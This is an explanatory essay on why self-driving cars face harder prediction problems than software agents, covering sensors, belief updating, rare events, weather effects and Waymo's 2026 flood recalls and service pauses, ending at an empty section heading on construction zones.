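# Why the physical world is harder to predict than software: weather, roadworks, unusual drivers and mixed traffic as problems for self-driving cars and robots

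## Why streets are harder to predict than software

Embodied AI, such as a self-driving car or a warehouse robot, is artificial intelligence that senses and moves in the physical world. It shares much of its technology with AI that handles only text or code, but the results of its actions are harder to foresee. This difference is the predictability gap. A chess program can compute exactly how the board will look after a move, but the software in a car that starts to change lanes can only estimate how the driver behind will respond.

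Most of the public evidence about the gap in predictability comes from driverless cars. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving, with no person ready to take over. A robotaxi is a car that runs on such a system and carries paying passengers. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), distinguishes these systems from driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires a driver to watch the road throughout. Driver assistance leaves unexpected events to the driver, while the software in an automated driving system has to handle them or stop the car.

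### From sensor to steering

Before Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, carries passengers in a new area, it maps the lane markings, kerbs and stop signs. On the road, the car's computer compares live sensor readings with the stored map to find its exact position, because satellite positioning can lose signal. The map also serves as a prior, a starting assumption that new evidence can overturn. If the map shows an open junction but the cameras detect a temporary stop sign, the car should follow the sign. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that storing the permanent layout lets the onboard computer use its processing time for whatever is new.

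Three kinds of sensor supply the live readings. Lidar fires millions of laser pulses and times their return, which gives the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Cameras pick up colour and lettering, so they are used to read traffic lights and signs. Waymo fits 29 of them to each of its Jaguar cars. Radar measures distance and speed, and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Perception software merges the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed.

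The software must then predict several possible paths for each road user, in a scene that can hold hundreds of objects. These forecasts depend on one another. If two cars approach a gap wide enough for one, a forecast that sends both through it is useless, even if each car's path is plausible on its own. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke's slides from a 2025 talk, presents a Waymo model that treats driving as a conversation in which each trajectory is a sentence, and predicts all the trajectories jointly.

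Planning software then chooses a path and a speed. At Waymo, a separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Control software turns the approved path into steering, braking and acceleration, and the loop starts again with new sensor readings.

The textbook self-driving system has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that information is lost each time one module hands over to the next. Tesla abandoned its older code for an "end-to-end" design, in which one learned model turns camera images into driving commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Waymo's reputation for using hand-written rules is also out of date. The design Waymo describes in *Demonstrably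 Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) falls between the modular and end-to-end approaches. Its parts pass learned signals to each other, but they also output explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. A fast component merges the sensor data for immediate reactions, while a slower vision-language model, trained on images and text, interprets the scene. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, but the slower model can signal that the car should take another route. Waymo acknowledges that such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own.

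Engineers narrow the problem by limiting the places, speeds, weather and hours in which they intend the system to operate. These limits are called the operational design domain. When the system cannot go on safely, it should bring the car to a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition. Waymo's cars carry a second computer for this purpose, along with duplicate steering, brakes and power supplies. These backups deal with broken parts, but they help much less when every part works and the software has misread the scene. Stopping can also be dangerous, because on a freeway the car may stop in a live lane.

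Self-driving cars can also use remote assistance, in which staff at a distance respond to a car's requests or suggest a path, usually without steering it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's agents do not monitor cars continuously. The driving system starts each exchange and can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported that Waymo told Congress these staff do not drive the cars, although some US personnel could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, which had happened only in training.

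Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that an agent who answers a car's request for help is taking part in the driving, not just giving advice. His example is a car whose software cannot tell whether a light is red. If the agent gives the wrong colour, the software has no independent way to find out in time. Koopman seems right, because letting the car reject advice helps little on the very question it needed help with.

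Remote assistance is also limited by time. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. A car at 25 mph covers less than three metres in 250 milliseconds. But Koopman estimates that an agent may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, and in ten seconds the same car covers about 110 metres. Remote assistance therefore suits a car that has already stopped or slowed, but is too slow to prevent an imminent crash.

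Companies have not made public how much driverless operation depends on these staff. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies 14 questions, including how often people intervene. None of them disclosed that figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Why most of the cases concern Waymo

Waymo appears far more often than its competitors in the record of driverless failures, in large part because it has more cars on the road. It had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

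Part 573 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires makers to report safety defects to NHTSA. This leads to a recall, which in US law is a maker's formal notice and repair of a defect. For a robotaxi, the repair is usually a software update or a limit on where the car drives. The filings describe what went wrong in some detail. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives the date of the flooded-road incident that led to the recall and the road's speed limit. When Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems over closed freeway construction zones in June 2026, NHTSA (2026) told the company that the agency was making the information public.

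Crash reports are a second source, and they are good evidence of how a particular failure happened. Companies named in NHTSA's order must report a crash above certain thresholds of harm if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it. They do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the raw counts are not enough to rank companies by how often their cars fail. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential, including the narrative and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, which are the two most useful fields on the form for studying unexpected events.

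### Five differences between a street and a game

In 2016 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told an interviewer that the brute-force methods behind IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, and behind programs that play Atari games would not extend to driving on streets. When he reprinted the remarks in 2023, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, he admitted that rain and snow had become less of a problem. His specific complaints are now dated, but his contrast between driving and games holds up better.

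A self-driving car can observe less of its surroundings than a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software over many steps) can observe of its project. The agent can usually open any file and print the value of any variable. On a street, a parked van hides whatever is behind it, and no sensor on the market measures whether the driver at the junction has noticed the self-driving car.

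Road rules can also change by the hour, whereas the rules of chess are fixed and a programmer can freeze the version of every tool a project uses. Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is leaning on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good training set contains all three objects, but the correct behaviour depends on how they relate to each other.

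Mistakes are also easier to undo in software than on the street. A coding agent that deletes the wrong function can restore it from the project's history, and a simulator can be reset. A car can brake to change what happens next, but it can't reverse what has already happened.

A software agent can also usually work on a bug for an hour and find the files as it left them. A car at 40 mph travels 18 metres during each second of computation, and stopping to allow more time can be dangerous because there may be a truck behind. Yu and colleagues regard the conflict between slow reasoning and the need for control within milliseconds as unresolved.

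Finally, a driving system cannot learn from a million real collisions the way a program can learn from a million lost games of chess, which use only some electricity. Engineers also cannot schedule rare events on real roads, such as a driver swerving across three lanes of a freeway. Simulators allow many trials without real crashes, but they are a poor substitute if the simulated traffic behaves unrealistically. Waymo found that replaying recorded traffic was not enough, because the recorded cars do not react to the car being tested.

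### Updating a belief about what is hidden

The standard mathematical description of acting step by step starts with a state s (everything relevant about the situation), an action a, and a transition probability P(s'|s,a), the chance that the next state will be s' after action a in state s. In chess, a player's own move leads to a single position with probability 1. The opponent's reply is uncertain, but the rules limit it to a short list of moves. In a simulator, a programmer has defined P, explicitly or implicitly.

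On a road nobody has the true P, and the car's computer does not have s either. It has observations, each partial and noisy. In place of the state, a planner can work with a belief b(s), which assigns a probability to every state that might be the real one. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it computes a new belief:

b'(s') ∝ P(o|s') × Σ P(s'|s,a) b(s), with the sum running over all states s.

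The sum uses the old belief and the action to predict how likely each new state is. The factor P(o|s') then raises the probability of states that would have made the observation likely and lowers the probability of the others. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so a last step rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Theorists call this type of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The full sum is far too large to compute, so real driving software approximates the calculation or learns something that serves the same purpose.

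In an example with invented figures, a car approaches a van parked at the kerb. Past experience of such streets gives a 5% chance that someone is standing hidden behind it. The sensors scan the gap under the van and detect no feet. If someone were there, the wheels and the kerb would hide their feet 40% of the time. If nobody were there, the sensors would correctly report no feet 98% of the time. The chance that someone is there but undetected is therefore 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020, and the chance that nobody is there and the sensors report no feet is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. Given that the sensors detected no feet, the updated chance that someone is there is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.931), or about 2.1%.

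Now a ball rolls out from behind the van. Yu and colleagues use a rolling ball as their example of an inference that a human driver makes at once and a simple perception-to-braking reflex would miss. Suppose that a ball appears at such a moment 5% of the time when a person is behind the van, and 0.1% of the time when nobody is. Multiplying by the earlier probabilities gives 0.021 × 0.05 = 0.00105 for a person and 0.979 × 0.001 = 0.00098 for nobody, so the probability that someone is there rises to about 52%. If a hidden child runs after a ball within the next second or two 30% of the time, the chance of a child in the lane is roughly 16%. That is ample reason to brake, even though no sensor has detected a child.

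The answer depends heavily on the 0.1%. Beside a playground, where stray balls are common, that figure might be 1%, and then the belief rises only to about 10%. A system gets such numbers from past data, either directly or implicitly through a trained model. If the data contain no balls, the system has no numbers to use in the calculation.

### Chance, ignorance and things with no name

The van example contains two kinds of uncertainty. The car may not be able to tell whether a child is behind the van, but a better angle would settle it. The car also can't be sure which way a pedestrian at the kerb will step in the next second, because the pedestrian may not have decided, so the sensible response is to leave room. Researchers call this second kind, which more data would not remove, aleatoric uncertainty (or more plainly, chance variation).

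More data or a better model would reduce uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. Koopman describes a system trained on dry roads and wet roads that then drives on a damp one after the rain has stopped. Without examples of damp roads, it may arbitrarily treat the surface as fully dry or fully wet. Engineers can fix this by collecting data on damp roads.

An unmodelled event is one for which the system has no category. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. Under the updating formula, a possibility missing from the list of states has a belief of zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of evidence still gives zero. The beliefs in the remaining possibilities must still add up to 1, so the system can become confident in whichever wrong answer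 fits the evidence least badly.

A driving system's main safeguard is to request remote assistance when its confidence is low, but Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be over-confident on precisely the inputs that its training data lacked. He says getting a robotaxi to recognise when to call for help is "far from a solved problem". Olson is fairly relaxed about the disco ball because general-purpose vision software copes with odd objects quite well, but he worries more about odd behaviour.

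### The arithmetic of rare events

Rare events matter because there are so many kinds of them that together they are common, a pattern known as the long tail. If there were 10,000 kinds, and a car met each one on average once in 100 million miles, it would meet a rare event every 10,000 miles on average.

Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one surprise a year. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, which on these assumptions means 400 surprises a week. At the same mileage per car, a fleet of 20,000 would meet about 2,700 a week. The number rises with mileage even if the cars get no worse. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) pairs the two trends in its headline, and by this arithmetic they should go together unless the software improves as fast as the fleet grows.

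In this simple version, a fleet that drives enough will meet nearly every rare kind of event. After 200 million miles it has met each kind twice on average. The standard formula for random arrivals gives a chance of e⁻², or 13.5%, that it has never met a given kind, so about 1,350 kinds are still unseen. After a billion miles, probably none or one remains.

Real tails are harder to cover because some kinds of event are rarer than others. If a million further kinds each occurred once in 10 billion miles, together they would add another surprise every 10,000 miles, just like the first group, but 200 million miles of driving would have uncovered only about 2% of them. Koopman compares this to learning about a lottery from a million purchased tickets. The sample looks enormous but almost certainly contains no grand prize, which in his comparison represents a severe crash.

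A figure like 10,000 could easily come from combinations, since 50 ordinary features of a street scene, taken three at a time, give 19,600 different trios. Most of those are harmless. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, has said that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is useful, which suggests that a company must record a lot of ordinary driving to find the useful part.

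The count also depends on the system, which makes the pessimistic argument weaker than it looks. A mattress, a ladder and a fallen branch are three kinds of event for software that needs separate training on each, but only one for software that classes them all as solid objects in the lane. Olson argues that trying to collect every case fails because there are too many rare ones, and that a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons copes by reasoning about unfamiliar scenes. He has a commercial interest because he sells a system built on that idea, but his reasoning is sound. Software that generalises well has fewer kinds of rare event to handle, though how many fewer for the systems now on the road is an empirical question that calculation alone can't answer.

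### How small errors grow

Errors can also build up when nothing unusual happens. One way to build a driving system is imitation learning, in which developers record human drivers and train a model to do what they did in each situation. In a 2010 paper, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell found that this method's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task.

Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations like those in the recordings, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes did not affect what came next, the expected number would be εT. But a driving mistake moves the car. A slight drift puts it closer to the kerb than the human drivers ever were, where the recordings contain no examples, so another mistake becomes more likely and the car drifts further. In the worst case, a mistake at step t makes every later step a mistake too. Summing over the steps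 gives an expected total of ε × (T + (T−1) + … + 1), which is about εT²/2.

With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if errors are independent and about 5 in the worst case. Doubling the number of steps raises these figures to 0.2 and about 20. The worst-case figure is an upper bound, and a car that can steer back to the middle of its lane will do much better. But skilled human drivers provide few examples of steering back, because they seldom get into trouble.

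Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a remedy the following year. The trained model acts, an expert marks what it should have done in the situations it got itself into, and the model is trained again. The process that Waymo described in 2025 is similar. The company once relied heavily on data from human drivers, but it now has far more mileage from driverless cars. Software called the Critic flags poor driving, engineers generate better alternatives as new training data, and the system also practises in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its actions. The 2010 result therefore doesn't describe a 2026 robotaxi on a familiar street well. It applies more to situations that the fleet has not yet reached, or that the Critic fails to flag. Retraining also does not always work. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful effort to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school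 buses.

### How far the contrast holds

Software that faces the public can also be hard to predict, so the contrast with streets is only partial. A website can change its layout overnight and break an agent that relied on the old one. Unlike snowstorms, attackers study a defence and design around it.

The physics of driving is stable. The distance a car needs to brake from speed v is roughly v²/(2μg), where g is the strength of gravity and μ measures the grip between tyre and road. From 40 mph that is about 23 metres on dry asphalt (μ near 0.7), 41 metres on a wet road (0.4) and 163 metres on ice (0.1). The same formula applies on every surface, but the car lacks the value of μ for road it has not yet reached. People can also make a physical place regular, as they do in many warehouses. The difference in predictability between streets and software therefore comes from streets being open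 and shared with people, and has little to do with their being physical.

Self-driving cars also fail in everyday situations, such as meeting a school bus. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then moved off again before it had switched off its lights or folded back its stop arm. Koopman would still call this an edge case, because he defines the term as anything under-represented in training. He says himself that, by this definition, every mistake without an equipment fault is an edge case. The definition helps engineers decide what to fix, but it doesn't explain why the mistake happened, and an operator that blames a mistake around a school bus on rarity deserves little sympathy.

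AI's uneven progress is the strongest evidence that streets are in some sense harder to predict than software. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can do this without foreseeing every consequence, because an agent can write code, run it, read the error message and try again. Each of these steps depends on an environment that doesn't change while the agent works and can be reset.

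AI models still make visual mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

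That 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate, and it depends on the mix of questions. But other tests had similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) asked models 2,876 short visual questions and found consistent weaknesses on tasks that are easy for people. *StateSight* (2026) tested whether models can reconstruct a spatial arrangement from pictures. Misreading the image caused the largest group of errors, ahead of faulty reasoning.

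These tests used general-purpose models, and none put a model in a car. A robotaxi also has lidar, which measures shapes and distances directly. Yu and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in driving has moved from perception to reasoning, though they add that perception is not fully solved. These positions are compatible, because lidar can establish that a person is standing in the road with one arm raised, but telling whether the arm means "stop", "come on" or "taxi" takes cameras and a vision-language model. Waymo uses such models for hints about scenes like this, including a police officer's hand signals.

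Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbols. Letting a model reason for longer is a standard way to improve its answers, but a car approaching a police officer at 25 mph has little time. This finding suggests that even with more time, the car would not be much better at correcting a misread gesture.

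## Flooded roads, rain, fog and snow

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but kept going, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek. No one was hurt, and crews recovered the car four days later, according to WDBO. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the city earlier that month.

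In its defect report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that could be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and Waymo reported that all of them had the defect. Because the cars share their software, any of them might have made the same mistake at the same spot, whereas when one human driver misjudges a flood, the next may well judge it correctly.

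The car had detected the hazard, so the mistake was in how the software responded. The cause is not public, and Waymo left the form's field for it blank. The planning software may have slowed the car as a compromise between driving on and stopping in a lane with moving traffic, where a car behind could hit it.

Slowing down would be a bad compromise for a car that can't tell whether a flooded road is passable. Stopping is better whenever the probability that the water is impassable, multiplied by the harm from entering it, is greater than the harm from stopping. For example, if losing the car were 200 times as bad as stopping, the car should stop whenever that probability is above 0.5%. Slowing reduces the harm from a pothole under a puddle but does very little about deep water. It helps mainly if the car uses the extra time to learn more and can still stop at the water's edge.

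On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places where its vehicles were more likely to encounter a flooded higher-speed road. This interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain but did not settle how the software should respond when a vehicle still encountered water. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) stated that the final remedy was still under development and instructed Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo appears not to have filed that report by early December.

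### Atlanta, Austin and San Francisco

Exactly a month after the San Antonio flood, another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. By then every affected car had the interim remedy, which depended partly on weather warnings. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that the Atlanta car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. More than two inches of rain fell during that afternoon's rush hour. Waymo said one car needed recovery and the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026).

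AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) includes an account from Knudsen, a passenger in one of the Atlanta cars. The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself. It later got stuck a third time. Knudsen said a customer service agent had reversed the car out of the car park. Waymo replied that its staff can suggest manoeuvres but cannot drive the cars remotely.

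If Knudsen's account is right, the second stop was a different failure from the one in San Antonio. A car that enters water at normal speed has either failed to detect it or classed it as harmless. The recall also concerned higher-speed roads, so the interim remedy may not have covered an ordinary city street.

The church car park shows that pulling over, the usual and normally safe way to reach a minimal risk condition, can be unsafe in a flood. Engineers slope roads so that rain drains to the edges, and car parks often lie lower than the street, so the nearest place to pull over can be in the deepest water around.

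Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake, stopping when the road was passable. In early May, one stalled at water on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today. On 18 November, a storm sent water spouting from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco and flooded two lanes. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only passable lanes.

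Making the software more cautious would prevent some events like the one in San Antonio but cause more like the one in Austin. To reduce both kinds of error, the car needs a better estimate of the water's depth. One clue is the waterline on the wheels of the car ahead, which shows the depth at that spot. But drivers misjudge floods too. On the same morning as the Oak Street blockage, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars by floodwater elsewhere in the city.

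### What weather does to each sensor

Cameras lose contrast in fog because droplets scatter light from the scene out of the camera's view and scatter other light into it. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast against the background. If visibility is 100 metres, a dark object 50 metres away keeps about 22%. Rain leaves drops on the lens and makes the road reflect headlights, and a low sun can wash out part of the image.

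Lidar suffers more at the same distance because its light has to travel out and back. The power that returns from an object at range R is roughly

P(R) = K × ρ × e^(−2αR) / R²

where K depends on the laser and the receiver, ρ is how well the object reflects, and α measures how quickly the air removes light from the beam. In clear air α is close to zero, and the signal falls mainly with the square of the range. In fog the exponential term dominates. Visibility of 100 metres corresponds to an α of about 0.03 per metre, which leaves 5% of the signal from an object 50 metres away and a quarter of 1% from one at 100 metres.

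A lidar that can detect a dark object at up to 200 metres in clear air would have a range of about 48 metres in that fog. This range is the solution to R × e^(0.03R) = 200, which sets the returning power equal to the weakest signal the lidar can detect. Doubling the laser's power would extend the range by some 40% in clear air, to 283 metres, but by only about 7 metres in the fog. Rain usually reduces the range less, because the same amount of water blocks less light in large drops than in tiny droplets.

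Lidar also picks up false returns. A snowflake or spray close to the sensor can reflect enough light to register as an object. Software can discard isolated points that vanish by the next scan, but filtering too aggressively may also delete the few points from a distant pedestrian.

Radar penetrates fog well. Automotive radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so the droplets barely affect them. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, and heavy rain weakens the signal, though usually less than fog weakens lidar. However, radar gives a coarse picture. At 100 metres, a radar that can separate directions one degree apart can only distinguish objects side by side if they are about 1.7 metres apart, so a person standing next to a parked car can appear to be part of the car.

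Standing water is difficult for cameras, lidar and radar to measure. From a car's low viewpoint, a smooth surface reflects most lidar and radar pulses away from the vehicle, and the camera records a reflection of the sky and buildings. Ripples and missing lidar points can reveal water but not its depth. A stored map can help if it includes the height of the road. If the water's edge is 40 centimetres above the lowest point of a dip, still water there is 40 centimetres deep at its deepest. This calculation fails if the flood has washed the road away, and it doesn't show how fast the water is moving.

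### When the sensors fail together

Combining sensors helps because they have different weaknesses. Radar can detect a vehicle in fog that hides it from the camera, and lidar can work in the dark because it supplies its own light. The benefit shrinks when the same problem impairs every sensor at once.

Suppose each of three sensors misses an object 1% of the time in good weather and 50% of the time in a blizzard, and that blizzards make up 5% of driving. Averaged over all driving, each sensor misses 3.45% of objects. An engineer who treated the failures as independent would cube that figure and conclude that all three sensors miss the same object about once in 24,000 times. But nearly all the triple misses happen in blizzards, where all three sensors miss one object in eight. The true overall rate is about one in 160, roughly 150 times the estimate. These figures are invented, but the same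 error can occur in any safety case that multiplies average failure rates.

Snow packed over the sensor housings can make several sensors fail at once. Heaters, wipers and air jets help, but they can't always keep the housings clear. Software can also cause a shared failure if it gives each sensor the same weight in bad weather as in good. When fog blocks the lidar, an empty lidar image should count for little, but software trained only on clear days may treat it as evidence of an empty road.

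In 2020 Mario Bijelic and colleagues addressed this problem in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* with a network that weights each sensor by how much information its signal carries at that moment. They trained it on clear-weather data and tested it on fog and snow recorded in northern Europe. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) cites the work as showing that adaptive sensor fusion can cope with harsh weather that was not in its training data. That is encouraging for fog, where at least one sensor usually still has a good signal, but less so for deep water, because none of the sensors measures its depth directly.

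### Measured losses in bad weather and low light

Christos Sakaridis, Dengxin Dai and Luc Van Gool released a dataset called ACDC in 2021 to measure how much worse camera software performs in bad conditions. It has 4,006 images split equally between fog, rain, snow and night, each matched with a picture of the same place in normal conditions. The software must label every pixel as road, person, car and so on, and its score is the average overlap between the predicted and correct areas. Networks trained on clear daytime streets scored roughly 70% to 80% on such streets but only about 40% on ACDC. Night was generally the hardest condition.

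Much of that loss came from gaps in what the networks had learned, which training can reduce. By 2023 Lukas Hoyer and colleagues had reached about 70% on ACDC with a stronger network that also learned from unlabelled pictures of bad weather. These tests used single camera images, so they are a poor guide to how often a robotaxi with lidar and radar would miss a pedestrian. But they do show that a network that performs well in sunshine can perform much worse in other conditions.

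Crash records suggest that low light is a problem as well. In 2024 Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding published a matched study that drew on 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Cars with automated driving systems generally did better than human drivers in similar situations. However, their odds of a crash were 5.25 times those of human-driven cars at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times when turning.

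The study started from crashes and did not count miles, so its odds ratio of 5.25 does not mean that automated cars crashed five times as often per mile at dusk, as news reports often imply. Suppose 10% of the automated cars' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, against 2% of the human drivers' crashes. The odds ratio would be about 5.4, but that could arise simply because the automated cars did five times as large a share of their driving at those hours. Matching crashes on other features does not remove this problem. Dawn and dusk are also short, so the ratio probably rests on few crashes, and a robotaxi that another driver hits from behind counts as having crashed. The study gives a reason to look closely at low light in the systems of its time, but it can't establish how the cars of 2026 perform at dusk.

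### Grip, and why the car has to guess it

Weather affects the vehicle as well as its sensors. Braking from 40 mph takes about 41 metres on a wet road and 163 on ice. The car's weight makes no difference in the simple model behind these figures, because a heavier car has more energy to lose but its tyres grip the road proportionally harder. A reaction time of half a second adds 9 metres.

When fog cuts its lidar range to 48 metres, a car travelling at 40 mph on a wet road has 7 metres, or about 0.4 seconds, to recognise an obstacle and start braking. At 30 mph, the braking distance falls to 23 metres and the car has nearly two seconds. Slowing down is therefore a good response to fog, although it was a bad response to deep water in San Antonio.

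Krzysztof Czarnecki, who heads an intelligent-systems laboratory at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expects more training to solve many of the problems of winter driving, but not reduced traction. Cameras can recognise snow and a thermometer can warn of frost, so AutoTrader.ca's *Edge Cases Are the Final Frontier for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) slightly overstates the problem when it describes reduced traction as beyond the perception of AI. But thin, clear ice looks much like wet asphalt and has only a quarter of its friction.

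Tyre measurements also give little warning of a slippery road, because gentle driving uses only a small part of the available grip. If a car slows by one metre per second every second without slipping, its computer can infer only that the grip μ is at least 0.1, which is true of both ice and dry asphalt. To find the upper limit, the car has to brake hard enough to slip, and even then it has measured only the road it has just crossed. Cars in a fleet could warn each other about slippery spots, but the first car to reach each spot would get no warning.

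A self-driving car that mistakes an icy road for a wet one can brake too late. At 40 mph, it might plan to stop within 41 metres, but it would still be doing about 35 mph when it reached the obstacle. To stop in that distance on ice, it would have to be travelling no faster than 20 mph when it started braking.

Deep water takes away grip by lifting the car. A two-tonne car with an underside of eight square metres floats once the water is 25 centimetres above that underside, or about 40 to 45 centimetres deep on the road for many cars. At half that height above the underside, the water supports half the car's weight and the tyres have lost half their grip. The current also pushes the car sideways with a force that grows with the square of the water's speed. Steering and brakes work only through the tyres, so once a car floats, its software can no longer steer or stop it.

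### Suspending the service

In the winter of 2026–27, Waymo runs in ordinary rain and in San Francisco's frequent fog, but suspends service when it expects serious flooding. It paused service in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 after a flash-flood warning (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*). In May 2026 it halted rides in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, when it had already paused them in San Antonio. Tesla told its first robotaxi riders in Austin in 2025 that bad weather could limit or stop its service.

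Self-driving taxis are least proven in snow. In mid-2025 Waymo operated only in a few cities with mostly warm, sunny weather, according to AutoTrader.ca. Later that year Waymo named Denver and Detroit, which have snowy winters, among its future markets. Rain also limits delivery drones.

In the storm of 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service after its cars had already run into trouble. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The car on Oak Street was already blocking traffic at about 10:20. Around the same time, another rider, Edward Frazer, posted that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay. He said the car had pulled over about ten times and he could no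 longer reach support, which he guessed was because too many people were calling at once.

His guess is plausible, because a storm makes many cars need help at once. Waymo's national figures for February work out to 43 cars per remote assistance agent. If each car pulled over every nine minutes, as Frazer's did, and each stop took one minute to resolve, each agent would face nearly five minutes of work every minute. Rider support may be a separate team and Waymo may add staff in storms, but any service staffed for a normal day faces this problem.

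Waymo stopped earlier for the next storm. It paused Bay Area rides from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, citing forecasts of heavy rain, unusually high tides and official safety advice, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The pause seems clearly right, because San Francisco officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel and most of the trips it prevented were of that kind. But some people still have to get to a hospital or a shift, and a pause leaves them with one less way to travel when the alternatives are also at their worst.

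Suspending service early works for storms that forecasters can see coming. It is much less effective against a cloudburst that floods one underpass, and the Atlanta car reached floodwater before any alert. The law has rules for a system that leaves its operational design domain, but a change in the weather can put a car outside that domain while it is driving. Stopping rides also doesn't take the cars off the road, because they still have to reach a depot or a safe place to park. Neither the car swept away in San Antonio nor the one that needed recovery in Atlanta had a passenger.

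Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC that Waymo had returned to Atlanta too soon and that companies should have to show their cars can drive safely in bad weather and emergencies before they carry the public. Her demand is reasonable because within a month the interim remedy had failed to keep cars out of the water, although lawyers in her field can profit from robotaxi crashes.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, supported the May pause as a short-term measure. But he told TTNews that in the long term a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. He thinks Waymo needs more data on floods, which probably means a lot of driving with trained people at the wheel. Waymo did some testing of this kind in San Antonio during the pause, with specialists in the cars. Flash floods are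 local and often end within hours, so the specialists have to be on the right road at the right time to record one.

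## Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes and construction zones

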